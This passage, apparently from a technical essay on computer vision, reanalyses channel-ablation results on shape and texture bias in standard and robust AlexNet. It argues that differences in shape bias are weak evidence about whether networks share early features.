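On average, removing a texture channel from the standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of one as of the other, although the network as a whole followed shape in 65% of its correct answers. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the standard network's texture channels favour texture, while the robust network's channels favour neither cue.

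Their counts do not allow for how many answers of each kind there were to change, however. The standard AlexNet gave about 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers. If a channel affects fewer than twice as many texture answers, each shape answer is actually more likely to change than each texture answer:

2.8 / 2 = 1.4 times as likely

In the robust network, shape answers outnumbered texture answers by about 1.9 to 1. Since equal numbers of each changed, a texture answer was about 1.9 times as likely to change as a shape answer. In both networks, the less common kind of answer was more likely to change. This may be because answers based on a network's weaker cue usually win by a narrow margin, which a small disturbance can reverse.

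The finding that texture channels help with shape still holds after this correction, but the counts don't support the claim that these channels favour texture in one network and neither cue in the other. The averages also include channels from throughout each network, so they don't show how the two networks' early channels compare.

### What a difference in bias implies

A difference in shape bias is weak evidence that two networks have different early features. Retuning the normalisation layers can change shape bias substantially while leaving every filter unchanged, and the networks that Islam and colleagues compared diverged mainly in their last two stages. Texture bias is therefore little reason to doubt the weakest universality claim, that the same kinds of early feature appear in different networks.

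The stronger claim, that complete families of features recur, is harder to assess. The edge-trained network lacks at least one common family, colour contrast detectors, in its first layer, but only because its early training had no colour. This supports the view that shared training images explain much of why early features recur.

Stylized-ImageNet is a better test of that view because it keeps colour and changes the local statistics. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on it performed worse on blurred images than an ordinary network, and suggest that paintings may contain too much fine detail. If so, the first-layer energy profiles of the two networks should differ, even though their estimated shares of shape and texture units are the same. Comparing energy profiles and tuning curves could reveal this difference, which Islam and colleagues' measure would miss.

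Similar shape or texture biases are also weak evidence that two networks share early features. In Mummadi and colleagues' study, networks trained on edges and on stylised images gave nearly the same number of shape answers, but their first layers were visibly different. Determining whether two networks share early features requires examining those features, whichever cue the networks follow.
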